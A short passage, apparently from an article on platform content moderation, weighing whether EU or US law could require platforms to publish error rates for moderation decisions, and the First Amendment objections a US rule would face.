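The EU could amend the DSA to require such error rates, and Davy suggests that the existing risk assessment duties could already lead the largest platforms to publish better measures of accuracy. A similar requirement in the United States would face a First Amendment challenge. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A state could argue that error rates are purely factual and therefore easier to require,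 but platforms would reply that calculating them requires someone to decide which posts are hateful.
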